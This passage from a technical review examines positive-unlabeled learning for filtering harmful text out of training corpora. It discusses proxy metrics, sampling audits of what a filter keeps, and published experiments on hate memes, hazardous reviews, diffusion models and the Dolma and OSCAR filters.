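2α × (share of held-back positives flagged) + (share of the pool not flagged).

If SCAR holds and α is correct, this proxy accuracy equals the true accuracy plus α on average. Since α is the same for every classifier, the classifier with the highest proxy accuracy also has the highest expected accuracy. For the filter from the introduction, the formula gives 2 × 1% × 90% + 98.11% = 99.91%, and subtracting 1% gives the correct accuracy of 98.91%.

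But a filter that removes nothing has a proxy accuracy of 100%, so the developer would choose it over one that catches 90% of harmful text. The choice is also sensitive to the estimate of α, since any value above 1.05% would reverse it.

The second substitute, proxy AUC, can be computed without α. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the chance that a random positive ranks above a random negative. Proxy AUC replaces the negatives with random documents from the pool. In the case-control setting, its expected value is (1 − α) × AUC + α/2, which ranks classifiers in the same order as the true AUC.

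AUC can also mislead when harmful documents are rare. Suppose one ranking of the example corpus has 99,000 harmless documents at the top, followed by all 100,000 harmful ones. Its AUC is 99%. A second ranking has 90,000 harmful documents at the top and the other 10,000 scattered at random, for an AUC of 95%. A developer who removed the top 90,000 documents would catch none of the harmful documents with the first ranking and 90% of them with the second, yet proxy AUC would be higher for the first.

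It makes more sense to compare filter settings by their recall on held-back positives when each removes the same share of the pool, as the lift curve does. This would correctly pick the second ranking. The developer should then measure the chosen setting's recall on a fresh set of labels, because the best score among many settings is partly due to luck. With 200 held-back labels and dozens of settings whose true recall is 90%, the highest measured recall could easily be 94%.

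Wang and colleagues tested 17 methods on two image and two tabular datasets, and tuned each method with both substitutes and with true labels. Some methods barely suffered without true labels, while others collapsed. These are test accuracies on one version of CIFAR-10, where half of the test images are positive:

| Method | Tuned by proxy accuracy | Tuned by proxy AUC | Tuned with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
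| CVIR (Garg and colleagues' retraining step) | 85.5% | 83.3% | 86.5% |
| Non-negative risk | 82.0% | 75.6% | 82.4% |
| VPU (variational method) | 84.9% | 65.7% | 85.8% |
| Holistic-PU (labels items by their score trends) | 50.2% | 50.0% | 81.8% |

A published accuracy of 82% for Holistic-PU would be of little use to a developer, because without true labels the same procedure does no better than chance. Tuning by proxy AUC gives low accuracy for a different reason. P3MIX-E, tuned this way, had an AUC of 92.6% but an accuracy of exactly 50%, because it ranked the images well and then flagged all of them. This would not affect a developer who sets the threshold separately.

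### When the sampling setting doesn't match

The same study found a second flaw in published comparisons. Many PU methods assume the case-control setting, but most tests remove the labeled positives from the pool. If half of a dataset is positive and half of those positives have labels, positives make up 33% of the remaining pool, but the method's formula uses 50%. The mismatch grows with the number of labels, so adding labels can lower accuracy.

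The remedy is to put the labeled positives back into the pool when calculating the penalty on unlabeled items. On the version of CIFAR-10 above, with tuning by proxy accuracy, this raised the non-negative risk method's score from 82.0% to 85.5%. Dist-PU, which had been well behind CVIR, rose from 81.6% to 87.1%, the best result of all. Wang and colleagues say the correction consistently improves such methods, though Dist-PU fell from 73.5% to 72.6% on a second version of CIFAR-10 with different classes as positives.

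The correction changes almost nothing for a corpus in which 1% of the harmful documents are labeled. It matters mainly to a developer choosing a method from the literature, because many published rankings partly reflect which methods the test setup happened to suit. Wang and colleagues also find that no method is best overall and that some early, simple methods perform well.

### The gap to supervised learning

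*PU-Bench* and Wang and colleagues each sort methods into three groups, while *A Closer Look to Positive-Unlabeled Learning from Fine-grained Perspectives* (Dai, Hou and colleagues, 2025) sorts them into two. Methods in the first group, such as those using the unbiased and non-negative risks, estimate the supervised risk without deciding which unlabeled items are positive. Methods in the second assign provisional labels to unlabeled items and train on those. Dai and colleagues propose a framework that combines the two, with a new risk formula that uses information about sets of items instead of single items.

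*Noisy-Pair Robust Representation Alignment* (Zhao, Tu and colleagues, 2025) argues that PU methods fall short mainly because they learn poor representations of the items. Its method, NcPU, pulls together the representations of items that share a provisional label. Some of these pairs are wrong, and the usual formula gives wrong pairs the strongest pull because they start far apart. NcPU takes a square root in the formula, which gives correct pairs the stronger pull. It can also correct mistaken negative labels.

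On CIFAR-100, a collection with 100 types of object, NcPU reached 88.3% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for the best earlier method without extra negatives. Supervised training reached 89.7%, and 94.6% with the new formula. When both use the new formula, NcPU is therefore still about 6 points behind supervised training.

The same addition raised the plain unbiased risk from 61.7% to 83.7% and the non-negative risk from 71.2% to 87.8%. Better representations therefore improved results far more than the choice between the two risks did. All of these tests trained small networks on images. A text filter built on a modern language model starts with good representations, so it may have less room to improve and may gain less from NcPU.

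Accuracy understates the remaining gap between NcPU and supervised training. On xBD, a collection of satellite images of buildings after disasters, NcPU came within 0.9 points of supervised accuracy (87.6% against 88.5%), but its F1 score was 8.5 points lower (64.8% against 73.3%). The published scores imply that roughly 16 to 19% of the test buildings were damaged. Even with this moderate imbalance, accuracy depends mostly on the undamaged buildings.

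Zhao and colleagues also report that treating all unlabeled images as negative gives an F1 score of 2.4% on CIFAR-10. With few labels, a cutoff of 50% flags almost nothing even if the ranking is good, so the low score is not a strong argument for PU methods.

### From half positive to one in a hundred

In most of these tests, about half of the items in the pools or test sets are positive, and even in xBD the share of positives is more than ten times the share of harmful documents in the example corpus. On CIFAR-100, NcPU had 87% recall and 89% precision, which corresponds to a false-positive rate of 10.7%. With the same recall and false-positive rate on the example corpus, it would remove just over a million harmless documents, and its precision would be only about 8% because harmful documents are so much rarer there.

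A stricter threshold would help, but balanced benchmarks can't measure by how much. The example requires a false-positive rate of 0.1% to reach 90% precision. At that rate, a filter would produce about five false positives on a test set with 5,000 negatives, too few to distinguish a good method from a mediocre one.

In *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on a long series of artificial PU problems. Given the labeled positives and the unlabeled pool from a new problem, the trained model returns a probability for each unlabeled item without further training. On 20 tasks made from tables of real data, its average AUC was 0.882, compared with 0.841 for the best of four other methods.

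Positives made up between 10% and 90% of the pool in its training problems, and the target for the test tasks was half. The training problems also had at most 300 labeled positives and pools no more than twice that size. A pool of 600 documents from the example corpus would contain about six harmful ones. Liu, Chang and colleagues say they can't guarantee performance under extreme imbalance or with more than 20 features, and a text representation usually has hundreds.

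### Reading a random sample of what remains

A developer can't determine from benchmarks how much unsafe content a filter misses in a real corpus. Good scores on test documents don't always carry over, as Anthropic's researchers found with their synthetic documents. *Evaluating the Predictive Performance of Positive-Unlabelled Classifiers* (Saunders and Freitas, 2022) reviews 51 articles that propose PU methods and points out that many standard measures can't be calculated precisely without full labels. But a developer can estimate how much a filter missed without labeling the whole corpus, by having people read a random sample of the documents it kept.

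The filter from the introduction keeps 9,811,000 documents. Suppose reviewers read 3,000 of them, chosen at random, and find nothing harmful. If a share r of the retained documents were harmful, the chance of drawing 3,000 harmless ones would be (1 − r)^3000. This chance falls to 5% when r is about 0.1%, so 0.1% is the 95% upper bound on r. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives approximately the same bound. At that bound, the filter would have missed about 9,800 harmful documents.

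The filter in the example actually misses 10,000 harmful documents, a tenth of the total, so it would pass this audit about once in twenty tries. If the developer knows that 90,000 of the removed documents are harmful, the clean sample supports a claim of at least 90% recall. A claim of 99% would require a sample of about 32,000 documents with no harmful ones. The supported claim is weaker when harmful documents are rarer. In the version of the corpus where only 0.1% of documents are harmful and the filter has removed 9,000 of them, the same clean sample of 3,000 supports a claim of only 48% recall.

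On average, reviewers of the example corpus would find three harmful documents in the 3,000. With that count, the 95% interval for the number missed runs from about 2,000 to 28,700, which corresponds to recall between 76% and 98%.

The method's great advantage is that it doesn't assume SCAR or irreducibility. If reviewers also read a sample of the removed documents, they can estimate the filter's precision. They can then estimate α by adding the harmful documents that were removed to those that were kept, each as a share of the whole corpus. A sample of a few hundred removed documents is enough, because about half of the removed documents are harmful.

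### Sampling by score band

Most of the reading in a simple random audit goes to recipes and football reports. If the classifier is any good, the missed harmful documents are concentrated just below its threshold, and the developer can sample that region more heavily. Suppose the retained documents in the example divide into three bands:

| Score band | Documents | Harmful | Expected finds in 1,000 |
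|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 200,000 | 8,000 | 40 |
| Middle | 1,800,000 | 1,500 | 0.8 |
| Low | 7,811,000 | 500 | 0.06 |

Reviewers read 1,000 documents from each of the three bands, multiply the harmful share they find by the size of the band, and add the results. The standard error of the total is about 2,900 documents, compared with 5,700 for a simple random sample of 3,000. A simple random sample would need to be about four times as large to be as precise.

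The saving depends on the low band being nearly free of harm, and the audit offers little evidence of that. Even if 1,000 documents from this band contain nothing harmful, the upper bound on the band's harmful share is 0.3%, or about 23,400 documents. A simple random sample of 3,000 would have included about 2,400 documents from the low band.

An unknown subclass is most likely to be in that band. Suppose the corpus also contains 5,000 sets of instructions for making toxins, written like textbook chemistry, and the classifier gives all of them low scores because its labels include nothing similar. The 1,000 documents from the low band would have a 53% chance of missing the entire subclass, compared with 22% for the simple random sample. Sampling by score improves the estimate for kinds of harm that the classifier partly recognizes, but makes it easier to overlook kinds that it doesn't recognize.

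Developers can reduce this risk by drawing more of the documents they read from the low band, or by subdividing that band by something unrelated to the classifier's score, such as topic or website. Chemistry pages might make up 1% of the low band, or 78,110 documents. If all 5,000 sets of instructions were among them, a random sample of 100 chemistry pages would contain about six. This works only if developers think to check chemistry separately. Specialists can also find examples by searching for them, but this doesn't measure how common they are.

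### Correcting for imperfect judges

All of these calculations assume that reviewers recognize every harmful document they read. If they catch only 80%, the upper bound after a clean sample must be divided by 0.8, which raises 9,800 missed documents to about 12,200. A reviewer who wrongly labels one in 1,000 harmless documents as harmful would also report about three false alarms in a sample of 3,000, as many as the true finds. Rereading every reported document removes most of these false alarms and adds little work.

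Two reviewers who read the same documents independently can compare their lists to estimate how many harmful documents they both missed. Suppose a sample from the top band contains 40 harmful documents, each reviewer finds 36, and 32 are on both lists. The estimated total is 36 × 36 / 32, or about 40. The estimate is too low when reviewers tend to miss the same documents. If both miss the same four because neither knows a coded phrase, their lists are identical and the estimated total is 36.

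A language model can read far more documents than people can, and its errors follow a simple formula. If it flags a share s of harmful documents and a share f of harmless ones, and flags a share q of the sample overall, then

r = (q − f)/(s − f).

With s at 90%, f at 1% and a true r of 0.102%, the model flags 1.091% of the sample, and the formula recovers 0.102%. In practice, the formula is nearly useless for rare harm because almost all flags are false alarms. A developer who believed that f was 0.9% instead of 1% would estimate r as 0.21%, twice the true value. To measure f to within 0.1 percentage points, the developer would have to check about 38,000 harmless documents.

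Having people check the flags is much better. Suppose the model reads 300,000 retained documents, of which 306 are harmful. It flags 275 of those and about 3,000 harmless ones. Reviewers read the roughly 3,300 flagged documents and confirm the 275. Dividing by 90%, the share of harmful documents the model flags, gives 306, and scaling up to all the retained documents gives an estimate of 10,000 harmful ones. Reviewers do about as much work as in the simple random audit, but the sampling error falls from 57% of the estimate to 6%.

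This estimate depends on the 90% catch rate, which the developer has to measure on documents like the ones the filter missed. The labeled positives are a poor choice because the missed documents are probably harder to recognize. If the model catches only 45% of the missed documents, the estimate is half the true number. The problem is worse if the same model also helped to label the filter's training data, since it will tend to overlook the same kinds of documents in the audit as it did when labeling.

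Zhang, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *AURA*, study a related problem in which a language model judges which of two answers is better. They note that these judges respond to superficial features such as length, formatting and the order of the answers. They also warn that an audit based on the judge's own labels may preserve and amplify its bias. In their method, people check the cases where the judge's reliability is most uncertain, and the results are used to update estimates of its reliability on similar cases.

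The same approach could improve the labels in a corpus audit, but it can't by itself give an unbiased estimate of the missed share, because the documents that people check are not a random sample. The developer would have to record each document's chance of selection and weight the findings accordingly. Documents that the model confidently labels harmless also need some chance of selection. If people read 3,000 of those at random and find nothing unsafe, the upper bound on the unsafe share of that group is still 0.1%, however many documents the model has classified.

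## Experiments on toxic and other harmful content

Researchers have rarely tested PU learning on toxic text. *Multi-Agent VLMs Guided Self-Training with PNU Loss* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes its use on offensive content as limited. One of the closest experiments on text used it to detect dangerous products, not abuse.

### Hazardous products and bullying

In *Social Media Relevance Filtering Using Perplexity-Based Positive-Unlabelled Learning*, Kim, Wan and colleagues (2020) looked for customer reviews that reveal a product to be hazardous. Their positive examples were 2,010 incident reports about children's products from a US government complaints database. The unlabeled pool was 915,446 Amazon reviews, an unknown share of which describe a hazard. The test set was another 448 Amazon reviews, of which human readers labeled 97 as hazardous.

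The method selects reliable negatives from the pool:

1. Train a language model on the positives alone.
2. Calculate the perplexity of every item in the pool, which measures how badly the model predicts its words.
3. Take the items with the highest perplexity as negatives, as many as there are positives.
4. Train an ordinary classifier on the positives and these negatives.

No labeled negatives enter the training. Kim and colleagues tried two language models, one that counts short word sequences and one small neural network. They also tested the method on tweets about bullying, with 56, 112 or 225 labeled positives. These are the F1 scores:

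| Method | Hazardous reviews | Bullying, 56 labels | Bullying, 112 labels | Bullying, 225 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool treated as negative | 0.439 | 0.129 | 0.222 | 0.370 |
| Feature weighting | 0.843 | 0.632 | 0.660 | 0.704 |
| Rocchio + EM (negatives chosen by word counts) | 0.760 | 0.506 | 0.753 | 0.815 |
| Perplexity, word sequences | 0.756 | 0.765 | 0.786 | 0.787 |
| Perplexity, neural network | 0.855 | 0.740 | 0.777 | 0.782 |

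The reported scores overstate how well the methods detect hazardous reviews. Kim and colleagues state that they score only the positive class, but they report a recall of exactly 0.500 for the first method, which is impossible with 97 positives. Its precision, recall and F1 all match the two-class averages for a classifier that flags nothing. If the neural version's scores are also averages, they correspond to finding 83 of the 97 hazardous reviews and wrongly flagging 33 of the 351 others. On the hazardous class, that gives a recall of 86%, a precision of 72% and an F1 of 0.78.

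The large gap between 0.439 and 0.855 is weak evidence for the perplexity method, because a classifier that flags nothing at its cutoff may still rank the reviews well. The perplexity method beats feature weighting by only a handful of reviews.

Encouragingly, a classifier trained on complaints to a regulator found most of the hazardous Amazon reviews, even though the complaints and reviews differ in style. But it also wrongly flagged 33 of 351 reviews, a false-positive rate of 9.4%. On the example corpus, a filter with the same recall and false-positive rate would remove about 86,000 harmful documents and 931,000 harmless ones, for a precision of 8%.

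The tweets all contained "bully", "bullied" or "bullying", and between a fifth and a quarter of the pool was positive. With 56 labels, the perplexity method performed clearly better than Rocchio + EM. With 225, Rocchio + EM performed better, finding 88% of the positives with a precision of 76%, while the better perplexity version found 99% with a precision of 65%. The positive class included reports of bullying and posts by victims as well as attacks, so a filter trained on these labels would remove a lot of text that only discusses bullying.

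Searching by keyword also made it easier to select negatives, because even the tweets least like the positives contained a form of the word "bully". In the example corpus, the third step would choose the 1,000 documents least like the positives out of 10 million, and these would probably be computer code, garbled text and pages in other languages. A classifier could separate these from abuse without learning to distinguish abuse from news reports that quote it. A developer could first narrow the pool to documents that contain relevant words, but the filter would then miss harmful text that doesn't contain them.

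### Direct evidence on toxicity

*Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Model* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a PU study of toxicity, but it identifies the kinds of harm in a text rather than separating harmful text from harmless text. Kou, Chen and colleagues note that one request can involve violence, physical harm and fraud, while most datasets record a single category. Their training set has 88,762 examples, each labeled with only its most salient category out of 15. As in PU learning, they treat the other 14 as unknown instead of absent.

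For each category, the method ranks the training examples and marks the top ones as positive. It bases the number to mark on the category's share of a validation set, for which ten experts labeled every category. This share is the equivalent of α, but computing it requires labeled negatives, so a developer with only positives would lack it. On one dataset, the method's mean average precision was 0.503, compared with 0.445 for an earlier detector.

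Kou and colleagues also prove that filling in the missing labels gives a risk no higher than treating them as absent. However, the proof assumes that the filled-in labels are at least as reliable as treating the missing ones as absent, and whether that is true is the main thing a developer would want to know. Far fewer labels were also missing than would be in a corpus. The validation and test examples have 1.6 categories each on average, so recording one per example captures over 60% of them.

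*Harmful Visual Content Manipulation Matters in Misinformation Detection Under Multimedia Scenarios* (2026) describes misinformation detectors that reverse the usual class roles by using some known real articles, rather than fake ones, as positives and treating all other articles as unlabeled. A corpus filter built this way would start from trusted text, which is easier to collect than harmful text but much harder to make representative.

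Another common approach to detecting toxic speech is semi-supervised learning, in which a classifier usually starts with a few labels for both classes and then trains on its own confident predictions for unlabeled text. *U-GIFT* (2025) does this because toxic posts are rare and accurate labels are expensive. *Unraveling the Dynamics of Semi-Supervised Hate Speech Detection* (Ludwig, Alves Pinto and colleagues, 2024) studies how the unlabeled data and the method of assigning provisional labels affect the results.

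### Adding labeled negatives

Wang and colleagues combine semi-supervised learning with a PU risk. In their main experiments, they train on 100 labeled items from both classes and thousands of unlabeled ones. Their data include two collections of memes. About 30% of the memes in the first are labeled hateful, and about half of those in the second are labeled misogynous.

A small classifier first learns from the labeled memes. In each round, it picks the 500 unlabeled memes it is most confident about, and a large vision-language model checks them. The large model judges each meme in two roles, as a strict moderator and as a user who favors free expression. If both roles agree with the classifier, the meme gets that label. If not, it stays unlabeled. The classifier then trains again to minimize

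L = (1 − γ)(L_labeled + L_agreed) + γL_PU.

L_PU is the non-negative PU risk, with the labeled and agreed memes used as known examples and the disputed memes as the pool. The weight γ controls how much the disputed memes matter, and at γ = 0 they have no effect. For negative γ, the formula uses a version of the risk with the classes reversed. The table shows macro-F1 for 100 labeled memes:

| γ | Hateful memes | Misogynous memes |
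|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 68.4% | 60.0% |
| 0 | 72.7% | 68.8% |
| 0.1 | 71.5% | 73.5% |
| 0.2 | 71.8% | 72.4% |

The PU term raised the score by 4.7 points on misogynous memes and lowered it by about 1 point on hateful ones. The drop could easily be due to chance, since the test set had only 900 memes. The gain is probably somewhat overstated, because Wang and colleagues chose γ separately for each dataset using comparisons like this one.

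When labels exist for both classes, the PU term is only supplementary. The penalty on harmless memes can be calculated directly, rather than estimated from the pool by subtraction, so an error in α matters less. Wang and colleagues set α to 50% for every dataset, including the one where only 30% of memes are hateful, and report that other values made the results worse. The disputed memes also fit the PU formula poorly, because they are mostly hard cases, while the positives used with them include many easy ones.

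The method uses more than 100 labels, because a tenth of each dataset, or about 900 to 1,000 memes, formed a labeled development set. After every round, the method kept or discarded the new labels based on the score on this set.

Much of the method's success probably comes from the large model. With 100 labels and no unlabeled data, the small classifier scored 59.2% on hateful memes and 62.2% on misogynous ones. The full method raised these scores to 72.7% and 73.5%, but the large model scored 74.6% and 81.6% using the two roles without any training. The small classifier is worth training mainly because it takes much less compute to run, which would matter a great deal for a corpus of hundreds of millions of documents.

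Wang and colleagues did not train a version without labeled negatives, so the experiment can't show how much those labels help. In a corpus filter, that would depend on which documents are labeled. About 52% of the documents removed by the filter from the introduction are harmless. A developer who read 200 removed documents would therefore find about 105 labeled negatives, probably including many news reports that the filter misclassifies as abuse. Only about one in a hundred random pool documents is such a false positive. The developer should add these negatives to the random ones, not use them as a replacement, because the false positives don't represent harmless text as a whole.

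### Keeping unwanted images out of a generator

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. If its training data include unwanted images, it learns to produce similar ones. Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2025) try to prevent this in *Positive-Unlabeled Diffusion Models for Preventing Sensitive Data Generation*. They use a labeled set of unwanted ("sensitive") images and an unlabeled set that contains both sensitive and normal ones.

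Their method uses the generator itself as a classifier. During training, the model predicts the noise that the researchers have added to an image x. Its squared error, ℓ(x), is small for the kinds of images it has learned to generate. Takahashi and colleagues define the probability that an image is normal as

P(normal | x) = exp(−ℓ(x)).

They then train the model with the non-negative PU risk. This lowers the error on normal images and raises it on sensitive ones.

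Most of the experiments used ordinary categories as stand-ins for sensitive content. For example, the model had to generate vehicles and avoid animals. Each pool contained ten normal images for every sensitive one, a sensitive share of 9%, and the method received a share of 10%. The labeled set was as large as the number of sensitive images hidden in the pool. The table gives the percentage of generated images that a separate classifier judged normal:

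| Normal images | Standard training | Pool treated as normal, labeled images as sensitive | PU method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even digits | 90.4% | 90.8% | 97.8% |
| Vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 76.2% | 76.0% | 84.2% |
| Vehicles (STL10) | 82.4% | 82.2% | 94.4% |
| Male faces (fine-tuned model) | 86.6% | 86.8% | 97.3% |

In a test with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, the sensitive images were pictures of the actor Brad Pitt. The unlabeled pool had 64 pictures of other middle-aged men and 16 of Pitt, and a separate set had 20 labeled pictures of Pitt. The share of generated images without Pitt rose from 80% with standard training to 99% with the PU method.

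Takahashi and colleagues' results on image quality are mixed, though they conclude that the method doesn't compromise it. The Fréchet inception distance (FID), the usual measure, for which lower is better, improved from 26.7 to 19.0 for a fine-tuned model of vehicles but worsened from 30.5 to 39.1 for female faces. They also acknowledge that the labels must represent all sensitive images. If the labeled odd digits were only 1, 3, 5 and 7, the model would still generate 9s.

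Takagi and Sugiyama (2026), in *Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, leave the generator unchanged and steer it while it produces images. This is called negative guidance. If p(x) is the generator's usual distribution and c is the unwanted condition, they aim for a distribution proportional to

p(x) · (1 − P(c | x))^λ,

where a larger λ means stronger avoidance. The method generates a batch of images together. At each step, it trains a classifier with examples of the unwanted condition as positives and the partly finished images as the pool. It then gives less weight to images that are likely to be unwanted, and from time to time replaces low-weight images with copies of high-weight ones. Steering changes the mix of images in the batch, so the method reweights them to match the generator's usual output before using them as the pool.

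Takagi and Sugiyama prove that the results converge to the intended distribution as the number of images and examples grows. The proof assumes that every image has some minimum chance of being acceptable. This assumption conflicts with irreducibility, so most estimators of α, the unwanted share, would be biased, and the user would have to get α from another source.

In a test with artificial data, three of twelve clusters were unwanted. The average probability that a generated point was unwanted fell from 25.3% to 1.2%, the same as for a sampler given the correct distribution. A test with Stable Diffusion aimed to avoid Van Gogh's style in paintings of a café at night. The images' average score on a separate detector for the style was 0.235, about the same as the 0.238 for images chosen because they lacked it.

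Takagi and Sugiyama dropped the PU formula for CIFAR-10 photographs and treated the batch as negative. They explain that steering quickly removes unwanted images, so the batch increasingly resembles a true negative set. This agrees with the theory that a PU correction has little effect when the pool is almost clean.

These experiments are much weaker evidence about corpus filtering than their results suggest. A generator succeeds if it rarely produces unwanted images, which it can do by avoiding a whole region of possible images, including some harmless ones. A corpus filter has to judge existing documents, and each mistake deletes a useful document or leaves a harmful one. Neither study measures recall or precision on the training images.

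The PU correction also matters more for generation than for ranking. If 9% of the images a model learns to reproduce are sensitive, about 9% of its output may be sensitive too. If 9% of the images in a classifier's pool are sensitive, the classifier gives sensitive images lower scores, but the ideal ranking stays the same as long as the labels are representative. So the PU method's improvement in the table above doesn't imply a similar improvement in finding harmful documents.

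### Searching for harmful examples without labeled positives

In *Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (SAFT), Choi, Du and Li (2024) try to find harmful conversations in a mixed dataset without any known harmful examples to train on, so SAFT starts with less information than PU learning does. They study fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset.

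The method takes the language model's internal vector representation of each conversation and subtracts the dataset average. It then finds the direction v along which the centered representations z vary most. A conversation's score is its squared projection onto v, ⟨z, v⟩². Conversations that score above a threshold count as harmful.

The method works only if harmful conversations lie farther from the average than harmless ones along the direction of greatest variation. Choi and colleagues also used 100 labeled conversations to choose the threshold and the number of directions, so the method isn't free of labels in practice.

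They tested it on 3,000 question-and-answer pairs, of which 10 to 30% were harmful. When 30% were harmful, the best version had an AUC of 0.69 (chance is 0.5). It found 59% of the harmful pairs with a precision of 54%, compared with 30% for random selection, which means it also removed about 22% of the harmless pairs. With the same error rates on the example corpus, it would delete 2.1 million harmless documents to find 59,000 harmful ones, a precision of less than 3%.

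The error rates would probably be worse when harmful text is rare, because it then has little influence on the direction of greatest variation. If the average harmful and harmless representations are a distance D apart and a fraction α of the text is harmful, the difference between the classes contributes α(1 − α)D² to the variance along the line between them. That is 0.21D² when α is 30% but only 0.0099D² when α is 1%, about 21 times less. In a web corpus, the direction of greatest variation would more likely separate languages or topics.

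A few labeled positives solve this particular problem. The average representation of the labeled documents minus the average of the pool is

μ₊ − [αμ₊ + (1 − α)μ₋] = (1 − α)(μ₊ − μ₋),

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the averages for harmful and harmless documents. If the labels are representative, this points exactly from the harmless average to the harmful one, whatever the value of α. The two classes may still overlap along that line, but the developer no longer has to hope that harm is the largest source of variation in the corpus.

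SAFT made the fine-tuned model much safer than its detection scores would suggest. When 30% of the pairs were harmful, a separate moderation model classified 40.9% of the responses as harmful without filtering, 37.5% after random removal of the same number of pairs, and 29.6% after SAFT. Removing every pair labeled harmful gave 32.0%. Choi and colleagues suggest that some pairs labeled harmless also make the model less safe and that SAFT removes them. SAFT missed about four in ten harmful pairs but still led to slightly fewer harmful responses than removing every pair labeled harmful, so a safer model doesn't prove that a filter found most of the harmful data.

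Some later methods for finding unsafe training data start from examples of unsafe behavior. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2025) compares gradients, which describe how an example would change the model's weights during training, and treats an example as suspect if its gradient resembles that of a known unsafe output. The paper reports that the basic version often works poorly when the unsafe outputs are long, and proposes a correction. In one test, a safety classifier first screened the whole dataset for likely unsafe examples, so the search relied on an existing detector.

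The *DATE-LM* benchmark (2025) compared a gradient-based method for finding unsafe training examples with WildGuard, a safety classifier. Each method selected 30 examples, and the researchers retrained the model without them. Removing the gradient-based method's selections improved safety more in the benchmark's "homogeneous" setting. This method requires a gradient for every training example, which is practical for a few thousand conversations but would take a great deal of compute for a pretraining corpus.

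## Filters applied to pretraining corpora

No published study appears to use a PU estimator with a correction for α to remove harmful text from a pretraining corpus. Safety filters instead get their labels from online comments rated by people, web pages that are already tagged, or a language model's judgments. Quality filters, however, commonly use PU learning without the correction.

### Quality filters keep their positives

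A quality filter starts from text the developer considers good and keeps the web pages that resemble it. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) describes how OpenAI did this for GPT-3, using a classifier to remove pages that differed too much from Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit. Stranisci and Hardmeier rebuilt the method with 50,000 documents from one such source and 50,000 random pages from Common Crawl. DataComp-LM, a 2024 benchmark for building training sets, uses the same design with different positive examples.

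In PU terms, the chosen text is the labeled set and the random pages are the pool. The classifier trains on the whole pool as negatives, including the good pages in it. If 30% of web pages were good, the ideal score for a certainly good page would be only 77%. Developers can ignore the lowered scores because they need only the order of the pages. They can decide how much of the ranking to keep by training small models on different amounts and comparing the results.

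A gap in the labeled positives can make a quality filter delete good text and a harm filter keep harmful text. Both filters give a low score to a page that resembles none of their positives, but the quality filter removes low-scoring pages and the harm filter keeps them. A quality filter trained on Wikipedia deletes some good writing that looks nothing like an encyclopedia, though the developer can often replace it by starting with more web pages. A harm filter trained only on hate speech leaves fraud instructions in the corpus.

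Quality filters are also a poor substitute for harm filters. Stranisci and Hardmeier's quality filter based on Wikipedia removed 15% of all sentences but less than 10% of those that other filters had flagged as toxic. The version based on pages linked from Reddit removed 45% of all sentences and 31% of the flagged ones. In both cases, deleting the same share of sentences at random would have removed more of the flagged ones.

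Some of those flags were surely wrong, though. The sentences all mentioned people by name, and the most common matches on the two word lists included "married to" and "dick", which is also a first name. A filter meant to keep biographies makes no error by keeping many of these sentences.

### A filter trained only on harmful pages

The closest thing to a PU safety filter is an older, simpler method from *Perplexed by Quality* (2022). Jansen, Tong and colleagues worked with OSCAR, a version of Common Crawl sorted by language, in which some pages carry an "adult" tag. They trained a language model, based on counts of short word sequences, exclusively on 23,702 of the tagged pages. The filter flags any page with low perplexity, meaning that the model predicts its words well. Training uses neither a pool nor α, but they set the threshold using known negatives from The Pile, a curated collection.

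They turned to this method after ordinary classifiers had failed. All of the models in the table did well on their own test data, but most of them flagged an absurd share of a sample from OSCAR:

| Training data | Macro-F1 on test data | Share of web sample flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets (DistilBERT, a small transformer) | 91% | 78.7% |
| Tweets (fastText, a fast linear classifier) | 89% | 74.8% |
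| Adult web pages against The Pile (fastText) | 91% | 65.4% |
| Adult web pages only (perplexity) | 99% | 1.0% |

The third row supports using PU learning. The classifier's positives were web pages, while its negatives came from sources such as Wikipedia, video subtitles and company email. It flagged most of the web, probably because it had learned to recognize web pages. Jansen and colleagues didn't try using random OSCAR pages as negatives. The classifier could not then have relied on the difference between web pages and other text, and a few hidden adult pages among the negatives would have done little damage.

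Jansen and colleagues call the 1% in the last row realistic, but a filter can flag a plausible share of pages and still pick the wrong ones. In a file not used for training, the filter caught four of the 31 pages tagged as adult. It also flagged 1,225 other pages in that file, which Jansen and colleagues count as newly found harmful text without reporting that anyone read them.

A recall of 13% is hard to reconcile with a test score of 99%. Jansen and colleagues suspect that the training pages, which all came from the first 900 files, represent only some kinds of adult content. Another likely reason is that many of the test pages were near copies of training pages. A perplexity threshold of 4.22 caught most of the harmful test pages, and a model of this type rarely predicts new text that well.

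### Dolma: labels from online comments

Dolma, a public corpus of 3 trillion tokens, was cleaned with an earlier generation of safety filters. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024, *Dolma*) trained two fastText classifiers, one for hate and one for sexual or otherwise "not safe for work" text. They used ordinary supervised learning, with labeled examples of both safe and unsafe text from Jigsaw's collection of toxic comments. None of these examples came from the corpus that the filters had to clean.

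The classifiers scored each sentence from Common Crawl, and the pipeline deleted sentences that scored above a threshold. To choose the threshold, Soldaini and colleagues trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on versions of the text filtered at two settings. A threshold of 0.4 removed 5.5 to 7.3% of the text, and a threshold of 0.0004 removed 29.1 to 34.9%. The thousandfold lower threshold removed only about five times as much text because most sentences scored close to 0 or 1.

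The stricter filter generally produced better models, but Soldaini and colleagues chose the permissive one because they wanted at least 2 trillion tokens. Their filters for quality, toxicity and duplicates removed largely different text, so each one shrank the corpus further. They planned to start later versions with more web pages and use stricter thresholds.

The models improved with the strict filter, but this doesn't show that the filter identified harm accurately, because the tests covered general abilities such as commonsense reasoning. The highest toxic share that Mendu and colleagues report for any web corpus is 4.1%. Even at that share, a filter that removed 29.1% of the text could have a precision of at most 14%. Most of what it deleted was therefore harmless, and the models may have improved because much of that text was low quality. On the example corpus, where 1% of documents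 are harmful, a filter that removed 5.5% of all documents could not exceed 18% precision.

### HarmFormer: labels from a language model

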